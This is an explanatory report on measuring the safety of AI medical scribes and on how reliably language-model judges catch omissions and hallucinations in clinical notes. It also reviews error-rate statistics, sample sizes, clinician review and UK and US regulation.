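High agreement on overall quality doesn't show that a judge can find a particular kind of error. Fox and colleagues built a test for this in August 2026, after finding that the reference notes in public collections were unreliable. They listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the reference note against the list, and made copies, each with a single error. This produced 500 pairs of notes. The flawed copy leaves out the main statement of a fact in 298 pairs and contains something added or altered in the other 202.

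They tested eight judge designs, covering every combination of three choices. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supports the note, or also checked whether anything important is missing. It gave either a yes-or-no verdict or a score from 0 to 10. It ran either once or eight times with the results combined. The main measure, discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed copy below the clean one. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 0.5.

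The eight designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered content and between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions. A hospital would also have no clean copy to compare with, so it is more practical to measure how often a judge flags a single flawed note and how often it flags a clean one. The design with the best discrimination flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the clean notes, a difference that could be due to chance. Judges that gave a yes-or-no answer on completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the clean ones.

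The likely reason is that the judge can check an invented finding by looking for it in the transcript, but an omission leaves no phrase in the note to check. Asking the judge whether anything is missing makes it flag more notes, both complete and incomplete, but does little to help it tell them apart.

The gap also appeared with a Gemini model, which scored 0.95 to 0.96 on additions and alterations and 0.55 to 0.68 on omissions. But one Gemini design flagged about 20% of the notes with omissions and no more than 3.6% of the clean ones, so the very poor results on single notes don't hold for every model. To keep costs low, all eight designs also had to answer without reasoning first. When Fox and colleagues gave one of them a large reasoning budget, its discrimination on a held-out set of omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Current models that reason at length probably do better than the published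 range.

In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, a separate team (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with chatbot answers to patients. They tested how well three models, using several rubrics, could judge whether an answer left out information a patient needs. ROC AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of all answers. GPT-4.1 labelled the larger of the two datasets by applying physicians' criteria, but results were worse on the smaller one, which clinicians labelled directly.

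Their data also show that F1 can give a false impression of progress. When GPT-5 Mini used the simplest rubric on the larger dataset, worked examples and more detailed instructions raised its F1 from 0.54 to 0.67 but lowered its AUC from 0.64 to 0.58. Most answers in that dataset were incomplete, so calling more of them incomplete was enough to raise the judge's F1.

Even when the judge and the clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons matched fully in only 24.6% of cases. In one mismatch, the clinician's reason was that the answer didn't warn about weights that could fall on a pregnant woman's abdomen, while the judge's was that it didn't mention conditions such as pre-eclampsia that make exercise unsafe. Both points seem reasonable, so part of the disagreement is about how much a complete answer must contain.

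People miss omissions too, though apparently no more often than other errors. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the factual errors.

### Checking one fact at a time

Listing the facts first replaces the vague question "Is anything missing?" with many specific ones, such as "Does the note record the penicillin allergy?", which give the judge something to search for. Fox and colleagues tested two methods based on this idea.

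In their pipeline, a model that is given the transcript but not the note extracts about 39 facts. Another step removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by clinical importance. The judge then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the software flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

The other method uses a single model call. An automatic optimiser wrote its prompt by repeatedly revising a judge's instructions, and the prompt tells the model to list the transcript's facts and check each one. The method worked poorly until the team gave the model a large reasoning budget. The model gives a score out of 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

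| Judge | Discrimination, added or altered content | Discrimination, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support and completeness, score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Per-fact pipeline | 0.66 | 0.80 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Per-fact check in one call | 0.98 | 0.67 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

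Both methods are clear improvements, but they still miss most omissions. If 300 of 1,000 notes had an omission like those in the test, the single call would flag about 111 of them, along with 43 clean notes, and miss the other 189. It does better on the omissions graded critical, finding 59% of them, while the pipeline finds 40%. The pipeline costs about 45 cents a note, ten times as much as the single call, but it identifies the missing fact, so a doctor knows what to check.

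The list explains only part of the gain. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list but asked for one overall score, discrimination on the held-out omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact raised it to 0.79. Averaging those verdicts would lose most of the benefit, because one missing fact among 38 hardly changes the average. At a threshold that flagged 2.1% of clean notes, averaging the pipeline's verdicts found 7.6% of the held-out omissions, while the rule about critical facts found 20.6%.

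The pipeline is weak at detecting invented content, since a false statement doesn't remove any fact from the list. A hospital that used it would need another judge to look for hallucinations.

Both methods missed almost every omission where the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note, for example in the plan but not in the examination. The pipeline found none of these 57 cases and the single call found four. Fox and colleagues count them as omissions because the remaining mention is usually under a different heading. This is a strict standard, since a doctor who reads the whole note would still find the fact. Without those cases, detection rises to about 31% for the pipeline and 44% for the single call.

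The thresholds did not carry over to real notes. The team ran both methods on 261 notes from its census of three commercial scribes, which are products that draft notes from recorded consultations. The single call flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of those with no confirmed error. Some of these apparent false alarms may be real omissions that the census missed. With a new threshold set on these notes, the single call flagged 32% of the notes with a confirmed omission, at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

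Fox and colleagues designed the pipeline they recommend, and they work for Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools. A physician among the paper's authors reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which had given which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline every time. No outside clinician has confirmed that the omissions in the test are failures of documentation. The team has released the note pairs, the instructions and the judges' answers, so others can check the results.

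### Biases and shared errors

Language models' judgments can depend on factors unrelated to the quality of the text. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models on German hospital documents. When the models chose between two discharge summaries, reversing the order of the summaries changed the choice in 17% to 34% of cases, depending on the model. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, agreed with the experts 54% of the time when the human-written summary came first and 30% when it came second.

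Pakull and colleagues also report a bias towards text written by models, because most of the choices that changed moved to the model's summary. A preference for whichever summary comes first could produce the same pattern, so this evidence is weaker. Showing each pair in both orders and counting only consistent choices removes much of the order effect but doubles the number of comparisons.

Evaluators also worry that a model will favour its own writing, but the clinical studies that tested this found little sign of it. In Croxford and colleagues' study, GPT-4o judged its own summaries more harshly than another model did, and Buckley and colleagues found no systematic self-preference among the three proprietary judges.

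A test for self-preference can't detect shared errors, because a judge can be impartial between systems on average and still miss the errors that its own model family tends to make. For example, if a model writes a wrong maximum dose because its training data contained the wrong figure, a judge trained on similar data may accept it. A second judge that learned the same mistake won't reveal the problem, but a clinician who knows the correct dose can.

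A jury helps less when its members make the same errors. Li, Akhtar and colleagues consider three judges that are each wrong 15% of the time. A majority vote is wrong about 6% of the time if their errors are independent, but about 11% if the errors have a correlation of 0.6, so most of the benefit disappears. The 0.6 is a guess based on a finding that two language models give the same answer 60% of the time when both are wrong, which is not a correlation between their errors. The general point still holds, and it is a reason to use judges from different developers.

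Li, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 49 studies that used language models as judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the rest involved a median of three. GPT models served as judges in 36 studies and were the only judges in 27. Bias testing was absent from 36 studies, and only one study tested whether a judge treats demographic groups differently.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and reached a more favourable conclusion, that judges often agree moderately or strongly with experts. The two reviews are compatible, because this conclusion rests only on the studies that compared judges with people. The judges in the other studies may well be worse, but their agreement with people wasn't measured, so it couldn't affect the conclusion.

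### Why each criterion needs its own test

A judge can be good at one criterion and poor at another, and an overall agreement figure doesn't show the difference. The omission benchmark is the clearest example. The German audit found similar gaps between criteria, and also between document types on the same criterion. The judges' marks for succinctness were on average 0.3 to 0.7 points from the experts' median on summaries of nursing records, as close as the experts were to one another, but 1.1 to 1.4 points away on summaries of clinical reports. A judge therefore needs testing on each type of document as well as on each criterion.

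When errors are rare, choosing a judge by its agreement with experts can rule out the one that finds the most errors, even if agreement is reported separately for each criterion. Pakull and colleagues used language models to find clinical errors in letters to cancer patients. Recall ranged from 13% to 90% across models and instructions. The judge with the highest recall had the lowest chance-corrected agreement with the experts, 0.52, compared with a typical figure of 0.84. It raised more false alarms, which lower agreement more than missed errors do when most passages are correct.

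The audit also estimated that replacing the expert panel with language model judges would change the quality category for 57% of the marks and the winner in 42% of the pairwise comparisons. It used open-weight models, working in German, because European privacy law restricts sending patients' data to outside companies. Stronger proprietary models might do better.

Some newer benchmarks test their judges separately on each criterion. In *AI Consilium*, Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026) had physicians rate AI-written second opinions on 110 cases. They calibrated the judge separately for criteria such as factual grounding, management and safety, then used it on 190 other cases.

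The sample that physicians score can be small, but it has to contain bad outputs. Buckley and colleagues suggest starting with 50 to 100 responses from weak and strong systems, with at least two physicians scoring each one. That may be too few for a criterion such as omissions, because only a handful of the notes may lack an important fact. More cases can be created easily by removing important facts from otherwise sound notes, but the results on commercial scribes' notes show that the threshold still has to be set on real omissions.

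## From a score to a decision about safe use

Two ways of scoring the same notes can lead to opposite decisions about a system. In the 2024 study *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes*, a team at a New York hospital trained Llama 2 to write handoff notes, which tell ward doctors what happened to a patient in the emergency department. The team automatically scored the model's notes and those written by emergency doctors. Three senior emergency physicians then rated both notes for each of 50 patients from 1 to 5 (best).

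| Measure | Model's notes | Doctors' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.494 | 0.251 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| SCALE (support in the source notes) | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Readability | 4.00 | 4.64 |
| Usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

The model's notes did better on every automatic metric and worse on every rating.

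Much of the ROUGE gap probably comes from how the references were made. The hospital's existing handoff notes varied in quality, so the team spent 200 hours correcting and annotating them. It trained the model on 1,500 patients' corrected notes and used others from the same set as references for the test. The model had therefore learned the references' style, while the doctors had written their notes before anyone corrected them. The team instead attributes the gap to the doctors' brevity, shortcuts and jargon, which would also lower word overlap without making a note less safe.

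SCALE uses an entailment model to check each note against the source notes, so the references can't explain the gap in SCALE scores. The team observes that doctors often add things they know from elsewhere. SCALE counts such a statement as unsupported even if it is true and useful.

The ratings are also imperfect because the three physicians had helped correct the references, though this seems more likely to have favoured the model than the doctors. Llama 2 is an old model, and a current one might well write safer notes. Still, the automatic scores alone would have given a hospital no reason to suspect that the model's notes were less safe than the doctors'.

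### Errors per sentence and errors per note

An error rate can sound reassuring because of its unit. Asgari and colleagues found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences in generated notes, but doctors sign whole notes. If errors are independent:

Share of notes affected = 1 − (1 − error rate per sentence)^(sentences per note)

If errors occur independently, the probability that a 30-sentence note contains at least one hallucination is 1 − 0.9853^30, or about 36%. The last column of the table counts only hallucinations that could affect diagnosis or management. These were 44% of all hallucinations and occurred in about 0.65% of sentences.

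| Sentences per note | Notes with any hallucination | Notes with one that could affect care |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14% | 6% |
| 30 | 36% | 18% |
| 50 | 52% | 28% |

If 1.47% of sentences are hallucinated, a 30-sentence note has 0.44 hallucinated sentences on average. If these errors occurred independently, about 36% of notes would contain at least one. Real errors probably cluster in difficult consultations, which would lower that share. For example, if every affected note had three hallucinated sentences, only about 15% of notes would be affected. A hospital therefore needs the count of affected notes as well as the sentence rate.

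The omission rate has a different denominator from the hallucination rate, so the two can't be added together. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the same study's omission rate, 3.45%, as a share of the sentences in the transcript. Small talk lengthens the transcript and so lowers this rate, even if the note leaves out the same facts. All seven of the study's researchers are affiliated with Tortus AI, a vendor, which is another reason to want the count in more than one form.

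*MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, cites published hallucination rates ranging from 1.47% to 61.6%. The systems and texts surely differ in quality, but nobody can tell by how much without knowing what each study counted.

### The standard a reviewer applies

Reviewers who count affected notes must still decide what qualifies as an error. Fox and colleagues measured how much this decision matters. They ran 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, mostly in August 2026, and collected 565 notes. The consultations were mock UK primary care appointments, simulated US clinic visits and scenarios the team wrote.

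Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 checked every note twelve times, usually looking for one kind of error at a time. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to review. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then separately tried to refute each of these, and a third model decided when they disagreed. The panel upheld 618 of the possible errors, and 31.3% of the notes had at least one upheld error (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

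Some of the errors are alarming. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible on the recording, and the scribe noted an aspirin allergy. A doctor who believed the note might withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another note listed nifedipine, a blood-pressure drug, instead of the ibuprofen a patient took for menstrual cramps. Two of the scribes wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had examined the patient.

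The team then compared four reviewing standards on 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 possible errors in total. Under the strict standard, the reviewer rejects a possible error whenever it can justify the rejection, while under the lenient one it keeps any that a reasonable person would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor.

| Reviewer and instruction | Possible errors upheld | Notes with at least one |
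|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Every row uses the same notes and the same possible errors. Changing only the instruction raised the share of affected notes from 28% to 97%, and changing only the model roughly doubled it, yet a supplier could truthfully publish any of these figures.

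The standard can also affect a choice between products. The strict panel upheld a share of possible errors that was 4.5 times as high for the worst scribe as for the best. With the lenient instruction, the ratio was only 1.2, and the two worse scribes swapped places in the ranking.

Clinicians' checks suggest that the strict count is too low. Two clinicians reviewed separate samples without knowing the panel's verdicts, and upheld 32 of the 33 findings that the panel had kept. They also judged all 13 of the rejected findings they saw to be real errors, although these came from a group that the panel had rated highly important. The clinicians turned down only one of the 46 items, so they may have tended to accept whatever the software flagged. The 97% figure is also a poor measure of danger because it includes matters of documentation style. For a decision about safety, the strict figure seems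 more useful, as a rough minimum for these notes.

The overall share of affected notes is not an estimate for any real clinic. It depends on the mix of consultations, since the share ranged from 13.5% to 43.4% between their sources. The scribes also had no patient records from which to take names or dates, and the overall share falls to 24.8% if invented identities and dates are left out.

Fox and colleagues cite similar evidence from a vendor's research team. The team flagged 35.2% of notes, but only 9.1% when it accepted clinically reasonable inferences as supported.

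### How serious the errors are

In severity grading, a clinician judges the harm each error could plausibly cause a patient, which a count of affected notes doesn't measure.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined GPT-4's summaries of 100 visits. Of these, 42% had a hallucination, 47% left out something relevant, and only 33% had no errors. An emergency physician graded each error from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential for death), and the mean grade was 0.57.

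Most of the errors were minor, but three scored 4 or more, which means they could cause permanent harm. One summary reported vertigo, probably from a stroke, in a patient whose diagnosis was migraine. The other two errors were omissions. One summary did not mention that staff had activated the emergency stroke procedure, and another left out a patient's eye pressure reading.

The mean grade is a poor measure of safety because trivial errors lower it. If a system makes one error graded 6 and nine graded 0, the mean is 0.6. Another 90 trivial errors would lower it to 0.06, although the patient at risk would be no safer. Trivial errors don't affect the number of serious errors per 100 notes, which was three here. At that rate, a department that discharged 100 patients a day would get about three serious errors a day before anyone checked the summaries. With so few events, the true rate could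 plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 8.8 per 100.

The study has limits that matter for the worst cases. The false stroke appeared where software had left a gap in the researchers' copy of the note by removing identifying details. GPT-4 often filled such gaps with guesses, which would probably happen less with complete records. Only one physician graded the harm, so it is unknown whether another would have agreed. The model also dates from 2023.

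Averages hide a similar difference in the handoff study. The model's notes averaged 4.06 for patient safety and the doctors' notes 4.50, a gap of less than half a point. But 11 of the 150 ratings of the model's notes were at level 2, the second most serious, compared with one of the 150 for the doctors' notes.

The share of errors that are serious is also hard to compare between studies. In the scribe census, 476 of the 617 graded findings (77%) were critical, meaning they could plausibly change clinical action or safety. The census had discarded most minor errors before grading began, which raised this share and makes it misleading to compare with the much lower share for GPT-4's emergency summaries. Comparing serious errors per 100 notes would be fairer, provided both studies defined "serious" the same way.

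### How many notes are enough

The physicians in the handoff study found no life-threatening error in the model's 50 notes. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none in n notes is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that would still leave a 5% chance of finding none is:

Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

For 50 notes, the upper limit is 5.8%. The hospital admits about 21,000 patients a year, so at that rate more than 1,200 handoff notes would have a life-threatening error before review. The real number is very probably much lower, but a sample of 50 can't rule out a rate that high. Having three physicians rate each note makes the ratings more reliable, but the sample is still only 50 notes.

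| Notes checked, with no dangerous error found | Highest plausible rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One dangerous error in 3,000 notes would raise the limit to about 0.16%. The limits in the table hold only if the notes are a random sample from the intended use and the reviewers recognise every dangerous error. If they notice only half of these errors, the limits roughly double.

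At ten minutes a note, reading 3,000 notes takes 500 hours. Software could reduce the work, but by less than a hospital might hope. Suppose a language-model judge flags 300 of the notes, and clinicians read those and a random 300 of the rest. Even if they find no dangerous errors in the random 300, up to 1% of the 2,700 unflagged notes could still contain one. That is 27 notes, or 0.9% of the total, compared with the 0.1% limit that clinicians could establish by reading every note. A judge with very high recall would solve this, but the judges tested so far miss most omissions.

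A hospital can find dangerous errors faster by reviewing notes where they are likely, such as those of patients who have allergies or take blood thinners. This is a good way to discover how a system fails, but the error rate in these notes doesn't apply to ordinary notes, just as a classifier's precision on a balanced test set doesn't apply where the condition is rare.

Comparing products also requires more notes than many pilots collect. The 115-note sample from the scribe census gave a 95% confidence interval of 20.5% to 36.6% for the share of affected notes. Fox and colleagues warn that a sample of this size is too small to distinguish two scribes whose rates differ by ten percentage points.

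### Errors that remain after review

These counts describe drafts. The danger to patients also depends on how many errors the clinician catches before signing, and on whether anyone acts on the others:

Harmed patients = notes × share with a dangerous error × share of those that the clinician misses × share of those that lead to harm

Suppose 200 of 10,000 drafts (2%) contain a dangerous error. If clinicians catch 90% of these errors, 20 remain in the record. If they catch only a third, about 133 remain. Physicians caught at most a third of the planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages. At that rate, a scribe that made half as many dangerous errors would still leave about 67. Careful review can therefore matter more than a large improvement in the software.

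There is little evidence on how many errors clinicians catch in scribes' notes. The scribe census found an important error in nearly a third of drafts but didn't measure how many errors clinicians caught, so it doesn't directly show how many remain in signed notes. The catch rate may also depend on the scribe's accuracy. Fox and colleagues cite a workshop whose delegates warned that clinicians check less as a product proves reliable, an example of automation bias. Clinicians could then miss a larger share of a more accurate scribe's errors, though not necessarily a larger number.

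Clinicians sometimes miss errors when they review notes written by AI scribes. Healthwatch England, the official patient watchdog, collected 44 people's experiences for *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026). Several patients noticed errors that their clinician had missed. One patient, who worked in healthcare, found a wrong diagnosis in a summary and had to point it out. People chose whether to share their experiences, so the collection can't show how common such errors are. Healthwatch also says it is unclear whether scribes' notes are more or less accurate than clinicians' own. In its poll of 4,039 adults, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if clinicians clearly committed to checking the notes.

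*AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes another case from Healthwatch. A patient's test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a kind of nerve damage that occurs in multiple sclerosis. The AI scribe left out "null", and the patient then heard that they had the damage. Omitting that one word would barely change a ROUGE score.

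Doctors who use AI scribes find errors in their output. *Ambient AI in Primary Care* surveyed UK general practitioners in August 2025, and 141 used a scribe. Of these, 45 said errors occurred often or always, including 20 who described significant to critical implications. Yet 78 of the 141 rated the scribe's output better than standard notes. Both can be true because a draft can be more complete than a hurried doctor's note and still contain a dangerous mistake. The survey can't show how many errors the doctors overlooked.

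A hospital could measure the catch rate by planting known errors in draft notes from simulated consultations and asking clinicians to sign the notes at their normal speed. Clinicians may review more carefully if they know it is a test, so the hospital could also compare a sample of signed notes from real consultations with the recordings to measure the errors that enter the record.

### What health bodies and regulators ask for

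The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a US group of health organisations and technology companies, has published advice on testing software that writes discharge summaries. CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework* acknowledges ROUGE and BLEU but recommends neither, because modern systems rephrase the record instead of copying from it. BERTScore is optional, as it may help to compare models but is hard to interpret for a single summary. The framework recommends DocLens, which checks individual claims, and clinicians' ratings on the PDQI-9.

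CHAI's advice on choosing metrics is sound, but it isn't a test of safety. Under "Safety and Reliability", CHAI recommends measuring toxic language and repeating DocLens to see how much the results vary. Neither would distinguish a missing penicillin allergy from a missing remark about diet. The section on monitoring after deployment has headings for methods and metrics, but they are empty.

In Great Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) does not consider a scribe a medical device if its maker intends it only to transcribe or summarise a consultation for a clinician to review (*Ambient voice technology-enabled products*, 29 July 2026). The same applies to software that drafts discharge summaries for review or suggests codes for conditions that someone explicitly mentioned.

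A scribe becomes a medical device if it suggests diagnoses, or if it orders tests without a clinician's confirmation. It also becomes one if its maker claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning", even if it works exactly like an unregulated scribe.

None of these rules depends on a measured error rate. A scribe that makes serious errors in 10% of its notes could fall outside device regulation, while one that makes them in 0.1% could fall within it. Being classed as "not a medical device" is therefore no evidence that a scribe is accurate. In the MHRA's examples, the clinician reviews the output of the unregulated scribes, so the safety of these scribes depends heavily on the share of errors that clinicians catch, which hardly anyone has measured.

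NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to hospital trusts, requires users to review and approve any generated information before anyone relies on it for care. It also says boards should arrange training, incident reporting and continued monitoring, and consider the risk of automation bias.

NHS England gives more detailed advice in its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*. In the second version, it told organisations to audit their clinical documentation regularly and to collect monitoring data independently of the manufacturer. It also warned that scribes may work less well with some accents and speech disorders, and said that summarising software was likely to be a medical device, which the MHRA's new position contradicts. A third version replaced this one in July 2026. According to Fox and colleagues, organisations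 must now obtain the supplier's rate of errors and omissions, but neither NHS England nor the MHRA has set a standard for measuring it. Given the range from 28% to 97% on the same notes, a supplier's rate means little without the reviewing instructions.

The British position has critics. The Royal College of Physicians (RCP) warns that responsibility for inaccurate notes will fall more heavily on individual clinicians and trusts. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* describes objections that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products without any training in how to do so. *AVT* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, reports that HSSIB, England's health safety investigator, has opened an investigation.

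The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is at an earlier stage. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and invited comments until 19 October. AuntMinnie's *FDA issues discussion paper on GenAI medical devices* describes a possible approach in which developers would test a device on benchmarks, confirm the results clinically and then monitor it in proportion to its risk. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) stresses that the discussion paper is neither draft nor final guidance and changes no policy. The discussion paper concerns medical devices, so it would not cover a scribe that doesn't count as one.

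### Evidence for a claim of safety

The statement "this scribe is safe" is too vague to test. A hospital could test a narrower claim: "When our outpatient doctors use this version to draft notes of consultations in English, and check each note before signing, no more than one signed note in 1,000 has an error that could cause serious harm." Each part of the claim needs its own evidence.

| Part of the claim | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would not be enough |
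|---|---|---|
| Outpatient consultations in English | A random sample from those clinics, including patients with different accents and speech disorders | Results on mock consultations or from another specialty |
| This version | Tests on the version in use, repeated after each update | A published study of an earlier version |
| Doctors check each note | A count of errors left in signed notes | A count of errors in drafts, or a policy that requires checking |
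| An error that could cause serious harm | Written criteria, applied by at least two clinicians with access to the recording | A mean severity score or a high ROUGE score |
| No more than one in 1,000 | About 3,000 signed notes with no such error | No such error in 50 notes |

Few published studies come close to this. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* cites a review of 30 studies of medical summarisation. Two of those studies tested the system on data from elsewhere, and one analysed the risks to patient safety.

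One in 1,000 may also be the wrong limit, because doctors' own notes contain serious errors, and a scribe could miss the target and still be an improvement. The same reviewers should therefore check notes that doctors wrote without a scribe, using the same criteria and without knowing which notes are which. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's comparison that found hallucinations in 31% of its scribe's notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. The doctors' rate is needed to judge how much of the 31% to attribute to using a scribe. They also cite a comparison of eleven scribes with eighteen human note-takers, in which the scribes' notes were rated lower on every aspect of quality.

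Showing that a scribe is better than doctors takes a large sample. If 4% of doctors' notes and 2% of the scribe's had a serious error, a study would need about 1,100 notes in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A smaller hospital could share the work with others that use the same scribe in similar clinics, if they all apply the same criteria.

The evidence a hospital needs also depends on how the note will be used. If a scribe drafts a routine letter and the doctor reads it the same afternoon, the doctor has a good chance of noticing an error while the consultation is fresh. A handoff note for a patient on the way to intensive care leaves much less time to catch one. Starting with routine letters lets a hospital learn what mistakes the scribe makes when they are easier to correct, but good results on letters wouldn't justify using it for handoffs.

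An update to a system can make earlier evidence about its performance out of date. NHS England advises trusts to secure contractual rights to monitor performance, including when the underlying model changes. A hospital could keep a fixed set of recordings and run each new version on them before its doctors use it. It would need to know when the version has changed, but Fox and colleagues could not obtain a version number for any of the three scribes they tested.
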